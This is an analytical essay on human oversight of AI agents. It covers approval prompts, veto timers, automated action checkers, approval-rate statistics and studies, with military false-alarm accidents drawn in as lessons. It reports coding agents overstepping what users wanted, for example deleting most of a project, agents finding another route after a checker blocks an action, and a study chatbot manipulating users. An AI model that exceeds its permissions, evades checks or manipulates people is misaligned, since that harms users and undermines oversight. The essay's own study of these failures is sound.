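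Custodex sells an approval queue for companies that run many agents. *Approval Workflows* describes requests that expire after seven days by default, each with a countdown and a colour that depends on the time remaining. If every request keeps that default, the colour shows only how old a request is. A six-day-old request to transfer $10,000 would look more urgent than a new one to transfer $1 million. Reviewers can also filter the queue by urgency and approve a whole batch with one click, which makes it easy to clear the oldest requests without reading them. Custodex counts expired requests separately from approved and rejected ones, which suggests that the action doesn't run when a request expires, but the product description doesn't confirm this.

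### Why silence can count as approval

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, introduced a scale of automation that helps sort these products. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At higher levels, it suggests actions, then carries them out with permission, and eventually acts without consulting anyone. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, describes the levels in plain language, and three of them cover most coding agents.

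| Level | What the computer does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | Claude Code's permission prompts, Temporal's sample agent |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | Devin and Jules with their default timers, Gamecraft's countdown |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | An agent with its prompts switched off that reports what it did |

The pilots who managed automation "by consent" in Olson and Sarter's experiment were working at level 5, where an action runs only if the human approves it. At level 6, an action runs unless the human objects, so Devin's plan goes ahead whether the user agrees with it, is still reading it or has stepped away.

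The effect of the default is easy to calculate. Let u be the share of requests that the reviewer leaves unanswered, and H the harmful approval rate among those the reviewer answers. Then

harmful actions that run, if silence means yes = u + (1 − u)H

harmful actions that run, if silence means no = (1 − u)H

The same formulas apply to sound actions. Suppose the unhurried reviewer from the first section's example, who approves 95% of sound requests and 30% of harmful ones, now misses 40% of requests.

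| | Reviewer's own answers | Silence means yes | Silence means no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound actions that run | 95% | 97% | 57% |
| Harmful actions that run | 30% | 58% | 18% |
| d′ | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| c | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

The reviewer's judgement is the same in all three columns. But a researcher who counted expired requests as decisions would conclude that the reviewer had become worse at telling harmful requests from sound ones, and either much more or much less inclined to approve.

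The calculation also assumes that people leave harmful and sound requests unanswered equally often, but they may hesitate longest over the plans that bother them. If so, their hesitation would count as approval under Level 6, and more than 58% of the harmful actions would run.

Switching the default from no to yes adds 40 percentage points to both rates. As with approving requests unread, if 97% of them are sound, the switch is worthwhile only if a harmful action does less than about 32 times as much harm as stalling a sound one. The products mostly follow this reasoning. Devin and Jules go ahead with plans by default, and the user can often discard the resulting code, while Temporal's sample cancels risky actions by default.

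The scale doesn't include guidance on which level to choose. Canellas and Haga (2020), writing about automated vehicles, report that Sheridan later explained he never meant it as a prescription for designing automation. The scale also doesn't account for how long the human has to decide. Veto periods of thirty seconds and seven days both count as level 6, though a person can check far more in a week.

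### Why 93% approval may be correct

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts. By August its figure had risen to 97%, as mentioned at the start. The rise could reflect safer proposals, different users or less attention, and the two percentages alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

If s is the share of requests that are sound, L the legitimate approval rate and H the harmful approval rate, then

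approval rate = sL + (1 − s)H

Very different reviewers can all arrive at 93%, as these invented cases show.

| Requests that are sound | Sound requests approved | Harmful requests approved | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 98% | 15% | 93% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.9% | 93% | 0% | 93% |

The top row describes a careful reviewer, and the middle row describes someone who refuses at random. The reviewer in the bottom row stops every harmful request, but nearly all the requests they refuse are harmless.

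The real mix is probably closer to the lower rows. When Anthropic tested an automated checker for Claude Code, it assembled only 52 real examples of the agent overstepping what its user wanted. It explained that each example requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label the attempt. The 52 examples don't give a rate, but suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. Users who approve 93% of prompts would refuse 70 of those 1,000, and at most one of the 70 refusals could prevent harm. The rest would have other reasons, such as a clumsy solution or a command the user would rather run later. The refusal rate, whether high or low, is therefore a poor sign of how carefully users review prompts.

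Anthropic reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. They evidently don't approve everything the agent shows them. The comparison is loose, because a plan contains more to disagree with and users may reject one simply to ask for changes. But Devin and Jules approve plans automatically when a timer runs out, so if their users disagree with plans anywhere near as often, many objections may go unspoken.

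Approval rates also exclude requests that users have chosen not to see. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either bypassed permission prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. These choices could distort the approval rate in either direction. When users turn off prompts for routine commands, the remaining requests are more doubtful, which should lower the rate, while the least patient users drop out of the figures entirely.

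### What experienced users do instead

A February 2026 Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

This looks like a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something seems wrong. However, interruptions may have increased partly because users who no longer get a prompt before each action can object only by interrupting. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to continue, so they may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes a steady accumulation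 of trust but adds that some of the change may be users adjusting default settings to suit themselves.

Interrupting works well if the agent spends an hour going in the wrong direction, but it helps much less when a single command deletes a folder in a fraction of a second.

### Repetition and fast clicks

The trial with 1,053 paid testers, in which only 13.6% refused a planted dangerous command, also gives some evidence on repetition. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even the early rate is below the 20% that a completely exhausted reviewer catches in Turan's capacity model.

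Each tester saw only one planted command, so Anthropic measured the decline across different people, not within any one person. Those who had answered 50 prompts before the command appeared may have been fast clickers from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. Still, the commands can't have been too obscure to catch, because Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of them. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most prompts with that checker, so a similar trial by someone else would be useful.

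*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compares approval prompts to the warnings web browsers show when they can't verify a site's security certificate, and states that users click through more than 90% of these warnings without reading them. A 2013 field study by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, *Alice in Warningland*, found lower click-through rates across more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past 70% of certificate warnings in Chrome and a third in Firefox. For malware and phishing warnings, they continued past about a quarter in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox.

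Habituation to warnings in general can't fully explain such a wide range. The two browsers worded and laid out their warnings differently. Firefox could also remember an exception permanently, whereas a Chrome user who often visited the same misconfigured site had to click through repeatedly, and every click counted toward the rate. An agent that repeats a familiar request will inflate its approval rate in the same way.

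Akhawe and Felt did find a pattern that fits habituation: Chrome users clicked through the most common certificate error more often and faster than the rarer ones. But the most common error may also have been the one users had most often found harmless, in which case a quick click was sensible. Five years later, in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, Robert Reeder, Felt and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after they had responded to a real warning. Users gave many different reasons for ignoring warnings, and no single failure, including habituation, stood out as the main one.

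Most people rarely see browser warnings, whereas *Reframing LLM Agent Security* notes that one request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts. Browser warnings also appear because the browser has detected a problem, while most agent prompts appear only because the action belongs to a category that requires permission, so they give the user less reason to stop and read.

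### When automated checks filter the requests

The same survey, from May 2026, examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is running. Only five of the 59 research papers it covered dealt with this kind of approval. It found no product that used a language model to judge whether an action matched the user's intentions, although Claude Code's "auto mode", which Anthropic had introduced in March, has a model check actions against what the user asked for. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual subscribers and teams in August.

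In Claude Code's auto mode, a checker lets safe actions go ahead without an approval prompt. If it blocks an action, Claude usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to ordinary prompts.

Users will see fewer requests, but a larger share of them may be dangerous. In Anthropic's March tests, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and caught 83% of the 52 real dangerous ones. If 100 of every 100,000 actions are dangerous, it would block 83 of them and about 400 harmless ones. If Claude then asked the user about each blocked action, about 17% of the requests would be dangerous, compared with 0.1% of all actions. Someone used to approving 97% of requests after months of ordinary prompts would need to drop the habit, and the new requests may not look different enough for the person to notice.

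### When nobody saw a prompt

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness that had not yet caused harm. The researchers labelled the causes with the help of an AI agent, whose labels they reviewed.

Problems with user review were among the causes in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. Six reports involved both, so automatic approval was the only problem with user review in 74. In those cases, a clearer prompt or a longer countdown could have helped only if it had persuaded users to leave the prompts on.

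The researchers think that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to approve everything automatically. If so, urgency signals could do harm that approval rates would not show. A user tired of red labels and countdowns might switch the prompts off, and every later action would then run without a decision. In one report, a user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and it was still off when the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

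These counts don't show how often user review fails, because people post when an agent destroys their work but seldom when they read a prompt and refuse a bad command. The reports are better evidence of how serious the harm can be. Of those with a known outcome, 40% described losses that the user could not fully recover.

### What people say about hurrying

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without checking carefully. Under time pressure, the interviewees put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had done it. One said of rushing, "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality." Another said that when really busy, they might not notice that they had stopped thinking.

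Interviewees checked less when they were in a hurry, but also when little depended on the result or when the AI had done well before. Some did so deliberately to save effort for other work. One called the lapses a problem of discipline, not awareness. Since the researchers had asked for examples of careless acceptance, the interviews can't show how common it is, or whether the same people would have checked properly with more time. They do suggest that a deadline can shift a person's goal to finishing the task. Someone with that goal will look for signs that the task is done and may never ask whether the action is safe.

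Dissanayake and colleagues then watched 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that the automatic checks missed, and sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail. Participants often felt confident while missing the defects that passed the checks, but they readily identified faulty code when the checks visibly failed. One interviewee had described a similar shock after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

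A failed check is a machine-generated signal that made people look more closely, and it helped because it was evidence about the work. A severity label could plausibly help in the same way if it appeared only when something specific had gone wrong, but the experiment didn't test labels or countdowns. A label that appeared on every third request would soon stop helping.

### What approval logs leave out

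A log normally records what the agent asked and what the user clicked, but not whether the action would have done harm. A reviewer can judge that afterwards. For example, Anthropic had a model re-grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The comparison is useful because it covers real work, but users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier tasks. The figures also describe whole sessions, so they don't show what share of individual prompts led to a harmful approval.

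For some requests, no outside grader could know the right answer because it depends on what the user wants. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an imagined assistant should share in various situations. Their preferences differed, so sharing a location to book a flight might be fine for one user and unwelcome to another. People also made mistakes by their own standards, granting too much access or too little. The researchers trained a model that predicted participants' decisions with 85.1% accuracy, but such a model may also reproduce their mistakes. To score an approval properly, a researcher would have to ask users what they wanted, preferably when they were not busy.

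Logs are even less useful for showing whether urgency caused an approval. Suppose a user approves a request with a red label in two seconds. The label may have rushed them, but they may also have approved the same command ten times that day, or have been watching the agent and known what it would ask. Urgent requests also tend to arise in different circumstances, such as outages, than calm ones do. Custodex's dashboard reports the approval rate and average response time, and both could change for any of these reasons.

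The best-known figures on how people answer AI agents come from Claude Code's prompts, and Anthropic's articles describe no urgency signals on those prompts, such as countdowns or severity labels. Devin's thirty-second timer would provide more direct evidence. Cognition could record whether a person or the timer started each plan, and how often users stopped the work soon after letting the timer run out. Frequent stops would suggest that thirty seconds was too short for them to object.

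## Accident reports in which a machine's warning left little time to decide

Logs of people approving AI actions seldom record what the reviewer knew or whether the action did harm. Official inquiries into military accidents can often establish both, because investigators compare recorded data with what witnesses remember. In the cases below, people had only minutes to judge whether an attack was real, and approving the response meant firing a missile.

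### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies objects by radar. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was heading straight for the crew. The object was a British Tornado jet returning to base. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

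The battery crew made one check, sending a coded radio signal that equipment on allied aircraft answers automatically, but got no reply. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that its own crew didn't know about. The battery could not use a second, unencrypted code shared by all coalition aircraft because it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The battery crew fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed, and killed both airmen in the Tornado.

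The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world and were so broad that the Tornado met them when it began its descent. Training had taught crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had given them little practice at identifying false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. More careful thought within the minute might not have helped, because the crew did not yet have the most useful evidence.

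Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, as The Register (2004) reports. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined both incidents. It found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators learned to trust its software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights.

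Mistakes made up a large share of Patriot engagements even though the error rate was very low, as with warnings about rare harmful requests. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, yet the U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, which matches two out of 11.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. But *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing which warned that, after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, some of the skills officers needed to track other aircraft had atrophied. More control may do little to help operators whose skills have declined in this way.

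### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (Fogarty, 1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's reports.

| | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported to the captain |
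|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending rapidly |
| Identification signal | Only the code assigned by the airport tower | A code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside the civilian air corridor | Off its route and moving to attack |

The false identification probably began when an operator's equipment, still pointed at the airfield, picked up a signal from a military aircraft there. The false reports that the misidentified aircraft was descending are harder to explain, because the screen of the man who made them would have shown it climbing.

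About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. The captain had known of a possible threat for about four of those minutes. General George Crist, the regional commander who reviewed the inquiry, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

Several people had evidence that could have corrected the mistake. The console of the officer who advised the captain on air threats showed the aircraft's altitude, but the large screens the captain relied on could not. An officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgment. A crew member on a nearby American ship judged that the aircraft was carrying pilgrims. Another remembered passing this on, but the officer in charge did not remember hearing it. A sailor on the Vincennes checked the published flight schedule but overlooked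 the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

The Vincennes sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. The captain had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. He fired when it was about nine miles away, killing all 290 people on board.

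A medical team suggested that stress and "scenario fulfillment" could explain the reports of a descent. Someone convinced that an attack is under way may reject or misread information that doesn't fit. The machine's data were correct. The most urgent signal came from the man reporting the descent, who repeated his reports in every gap on the communication circuit and was yelling by the end.

Crist criticised the air-warfare adviser for passing on the reports without looking at his own screen. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* also names an officer whom the inquiry faulted for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. Someone who approves an AI agent's action from the agent's own summary, without opening the exact command, is in a similar position to the captain, even if the command is one click away.

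Even so, a correct altitude report might not have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably wasn't decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. By his account, the decision to fire came only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Crowe held Iran principally responsible and found no culpable conduct on the ship, but he recommended studying a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

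### Missile warnings that people disbelieved

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Robert Gates, later the US defence secretary, wrote that the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation (quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012).

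Other command posts received data directly from satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no launches. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Carter, reports that officers noticed discrepancies within a minute and took less than six minutes to establish that the warning was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

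Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, without the president aboard. Harold Brown, then defence secretary, told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for nuclear forces, but Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown wrote within weeks of the event, though he had a reason to reassure the president.

The immediate cause was simulated attack data that had entered the live warning system. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, blamed problems in developing NORAD's system on unsuitable computers and ineffective management.

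A different fault produced two more false warnings in June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) traces them to a chip that randomly replaced zeros with 2s in routine messages about the number of missiles launched. On 3 June the bomber command's screen showed two missiles, then more 18 seconds later. Crews started their aircraft's engines while the staff checked the warning. Within minutes, the staff concluded that it was false, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern and different command posts were seeing different figures.

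Starting the engines protected the bombers and was easy to reverse, so the staff did not need to determine first whether the attack was real. Firing at the Tornado or the airliner could not be undone. The staff could also check sensors that bypassed the faulty equipment. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people usually don't know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain its assessment is correct. If such a system merged all the sensor data into a single assessment, staff might no longer be able to check it.

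The correct decisions in 1979 and 1980 do not prove that the staff could tell false warnings from real ones, though the checks suggest that they had some ability to do so. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and 147 about possible threats to North America. None concerned a real attack, so staff who were strongly inclined to disbelieve warnings, or who dismissed every one, would have made the same decisions. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that came after a burst of erroneous data.

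The best-known case of a person disbelieving a machine's warning is less well documented. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker when satellites reported five American missiles, one after another. He judged the warning false. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the period as one of high tension over new missiles in Europe. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) relies on a 1999 Washington Post article, and much of what is known about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave long after the event. His recollections may be unreliable, since the memories of witnesses on the Vincennes conflicted with the recorded data within weeks. Petrov also may not have prevented a war, because Soviet forces planned mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards.

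### The report of twenty-second approvals in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israeli officers had approved strikes in Gaza on some targets suggested by an AI system called Lavender after spending about twenty seconds on each. The report relied on unnamed intelligence officers. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that its analysts examined targets independently.

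The two accounts conflict on facts an inquiry would need to establish, including what the officers saw and what else they or anyone before them had checked. The twenty seconds could have been the last step of a long review or the entire review. If the figure is right, the officers were under a different kind of pressure from the Patriot crew, who had one minute, because no approaching weapon set the officers' limit. Their pace could have come from orders, the number of targets waiting or trust in the system. Without records of rejected targets and the evidence for approved ones, the approval time alone can't show how well the officers judged.

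### Many causes, and decisions nobody investigated

These cases show that trained people sometimes accept a machine's label, or a colleague's account of what a machine shows, when a mistake will kill someone. They are a useful supplement to the time-pressure experiments, where participants had little to lose. But the cases can't show how often this happens, or how much more often when time is short.

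Investigators study a decision because it ended badly. In air defence, nearly all decisions to fire are hurried, so most mistaken ones would be hurried even if haste had no effect on accuracy. To measure the effect of haste, researchers would need to know how often slower decisions went wrong in similar circumstances.

Good decisions made quickly receive little attention. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. Crowe gave only one sentence to an encounter the day before the Vincennes fired, when another American ship, USS Halsey, warned away an Iranian F-14 that might have been a threat.

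Accidents can also lead organisations to overcorrect. After Iraq mistakenly attacked the USS Stark in 1987, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules emphasising that they did not have to wait to be shot at before responding. The Vincennes operated under those rules a year later. Such rules can make crews more ready to fire without making them better at telling an airliner from a fighter.

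Investigators also cannot easily separate the causes. A working identification system on the Tornado would have prevented the shooting even with the one-minute limit, but a longer limit alone might also have prevented it. The Defense Science Board acknowledged that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the Patriot incidents. The Vincennes crew had little time to decide, but they were also in a gun battle with a jammed gun, and the ship turned so sharply that books and equipment fell from the desks.

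The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* shows that early accounts of an accident can be badly wrong. Crowe first announced that the airliner was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. Details can remain uncertain for decades. The National Security Archive dates the night-time call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980.

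Even the Vincennes tapes did not record what the captain and his closest advisers had done at their own consoles. An AI company investigating a harmful approval could have better evidence if its software recorded what the reviewer saw, which details they opened and how long they took. It would need the same records for approvals that caused no harm, to compare with the harmful one.

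## Tests of better ways to present urgency

A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen marked a returning British jet as an incoming missile. The crew might have responded differently if they had known how often such identifications were wrong. Likelihood alarms give people this kind of information. An ordinary alarm is either on or off, while a likelihood alarm has several levels, such as amber for "possibly" and red for "almost certainly". The levels show how likely an event is, not how soon it will happen or how much harm it would do.

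### Alarms that state how likely an event is

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people do a tracking task while also judging whether four numbers on a display indicated a "signal". A simulated monitor told them how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that such "likelihood alarms" can help people divide attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their workload. But only four people took part, and the advantage over ordinary alarms appeared only under high workload.

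In a larger experiment at the Technical University of Berlin, published in 2014, 60 people ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered supplies while deciding which finished containers to repair, with a new container arriving every eight seconds. Half had an alarm that turned red for any suspect container. For the other half, the alarm turned red for the most suspect containers and amber for other suspect ones. Some people in each half could also click to inspect a container before deciding.

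| | Ordinary alarm | Graded alarm, amber | Graded alarm, red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, when inspection was impossible | About 70% | 31% | 99% |
| Repaired without inspecting, when inspection was possible | 1% | 1% | 63% |
| Inspected first | 92% | 92% | 37% |

When people could not inspect the containers, they made fewer wrong decisions with the graded alarm. But inspection improved decisions far more than grading did, and people who could inspect decided equally well with either alarm. Grading still saved them time, which they used to complete more orders. Inspecting a container is like opening the file that an agent wants to send. A designer who adds a likelihood label but leaves no time to open the file may be giving up the more useful check.

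Grading mainly reduced needless repairs. A later experiment in the same laboratory used similar alarms, and its reliability figures imply about 16 red alarms (14 correct) and 52 amber warnings (15 correct) per 100 containers. At the response rates in the table, someone with the graded alarm would repair about 13 sound containers and 19 of the 30 faulty ones, compared with about 27 and 20 for someone with the ordinary alarm. This assumes that people choose at random among alerts of the same colour.

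The later experiment compared four alarms and gave participants no way to inspect. It ranked the 59 participants by how many faults they missed and by their sensitivity (d′).

| Alarm | Share of alerts that were right | Average rank for missed faults (lower is better) | Average rank for d′ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, low threshold | 43% | 34.7 | 13.7 |
| Three levels | 88% red, 29% amber | 39.9 | 23.0 |
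| Four levels | 88%, 50% and 18% | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Two levels, high threshold | 69% | 14.0 | 51.6 |

The simple alarm with a high threshold did best, even though it missed about seven of the 30 faulty containers and the low-threshold alarm missed only about one. People acted on every alarm the high-threshold system gave but ignored many of the less reliable ones. Most people with a four-level alarm ignored the lowest level, so they were already treating it much like a simple, strict one.

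In related work from the same laboratory, the share of people who acted on nearly every alarm rose from 8% to 90% as the share of correct alarms rose from 50% to 90%. A red label on an approval request would probably need similar reliability to get the same response. Such reliability is hard to achieve when harmful requests are rare, since only 37% of warnings were correct even with the strict detector described earlier.

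Graded alarms don't always help. In four experiments with a cockpit display of nearby aircraft, Colcombe found that a lower alarm threshold, which produces more false alarms, made people worse at their other tasks. Three-stage alerts did not remove this effect. Alerts that used speech or other sounds drew people's attention quickly to the traffic but disrupted their other tasks.

### What alarm standards contribute

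IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical equipment, bases an alarm's priority on how bad the harm would be and how soon it would begin if nobody responded.

| Possible harm | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

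"Prompt" means that a person usually has time to prevent the harm, and "immediate" means that they usually don't. These levels combine severity with time clearly, but they cover only the harm from doing nothing. Approving a request can also cause harm, as with report.csv, and one priority level can't express both kinds.

EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems in industrial plants, focuses on how many alarms an operator can handle. For normal operation, it rates an average of one alarm every ten minutes as very likely acceptable, one every five minutes as manageable, and more than one a minute as very likely unacceptable. It recommends giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

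A coding agent that asks for approval every two minutes would exceed the manageable rate for plant alarms, though responding to an alarm may take more work than approving a familiar request. Giving 5% of requests a high-priority label may also be too many if the label is meant to warn of harm. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and 50 have the label, at most one of those 50 labels can be right, and reviewers would soon learn to expect nothing wrong when they see one.

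### Making people think first, or wait

Other designs, called cognitive forcing functions, interrupt people to make them think before accepting a machine's advice. One version shows the advice only after the person has given their own answer, as in the medicine puzzles described earlier. Another shows it only if the person clicks, and a third makes everyone wait for it.

A 2021 experiment tested all three online with 199 people, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a picture of a meal. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in three-quarters of the questions. In the waiting version, participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and its advice appeared after 30 seconds.

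| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forced thinking or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, and the three versions did not differ significantly. So making people wait 30 seconds may help them think, even though a deadline of the same length may stop them from thinking. But people without AI still did best on tasks where the AI was wrong, and forcing barely changed the overall score. These averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67%.

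Whether that trade is worthwhile for approvals depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose forcing has the same effects there, a gain of 19 percentage points on harmful requests and a loss of 5 on sound ones. If 3% of requests are harmful, forcing is worthwhile when a harmful approval is more than about nine times as bad as a needless refusal. If only one in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful approval has to be more than about 260 times as bad, even before counting the reviewer's time. Forcing therefore suits irreversible payments better than routine file edits.

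Later tests of forced thinking have had mixed results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the five contained a planted error. Before giving a verdict, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and a third had to do both. A control group did neither.

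People who looked for assumptions overlooked the fewest errors, but the difference was significant only compared with people who considered changed steps, not with the control group. This result therefore doesn't show that forcing questions are better than none. But participants rated the questions about changed steps as more helpful.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts this result. People who looked for assumptions had 0.45 times the control group's odds of reaching an accurate verdict. But the same analysis associates planted errors with higher accuracy, although people's raw scores were lower on those tasks. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had predicted wrong verdicts instead of right ones, in which case the questions helped. The experiment is weak evidence either way until the researchers explain the discrepancy.

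*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* found that forcing doctors to make their own assessment also didn't make them more effective at overseeing a diagnostic AI. The extra step took time, though the researchers suggest it might help doctors keep their skills. They also argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect malfunctions, since they can monitor many cases at once and don't have a patient waiting.

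### Warnings about manipulative AI

An AI's urgent wording can be manipulative, so a separate program might warn the reviewer about it. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested such warnings with 150 people who planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot. At ten points, the chatbot tried to steer them, for example by praising a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than a nearby alternative.

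The five tactics in the experiment were flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in unrequested topics and giving harmful advice. Urgency was not among them, so the experiment shows only how people respond to warnings about other kinds of steering.

Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions. When an animated dog barked and displayed a question to consider, they followed 53.7%. When they also had to type a reply before continuing, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. Explaining the tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance, with or without a writing exercise.

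The successful warning did not seem to make people better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative one. The warning may instead have made people more reluctant to accept suggestions in general, which is a change in criterion. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often warned and unwarned people accepted good suggestions.

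Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded far more warnings when these interrupted another task than when the same warnings came at a better moment. This suggests a modest use for urgency ratings, in which a system could interrupt the reviewer only for requests that can't wait and hold the rest until the reviewer finishes the current task.

### What approval screens have achieved

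The trial by Hossain and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on what an approval screen should contain. Harmful approvals fell from 55% with a plain prompt to 24% with a summary of consequences that linked the facts together. Showing a full log of the same facts produced most of that reduction.

The linked summary quotes the user's original restriction and names the exact file and recipient, using a record that the agent can't alter. It also states the combined effect of the agent's steps and links to the evidence. People who used the summary answered 82% of questions about the situation correctly, compared with 57% for the plain prompt. They also rated the work as more demanding (43 versus 27 on a 100-point scale).

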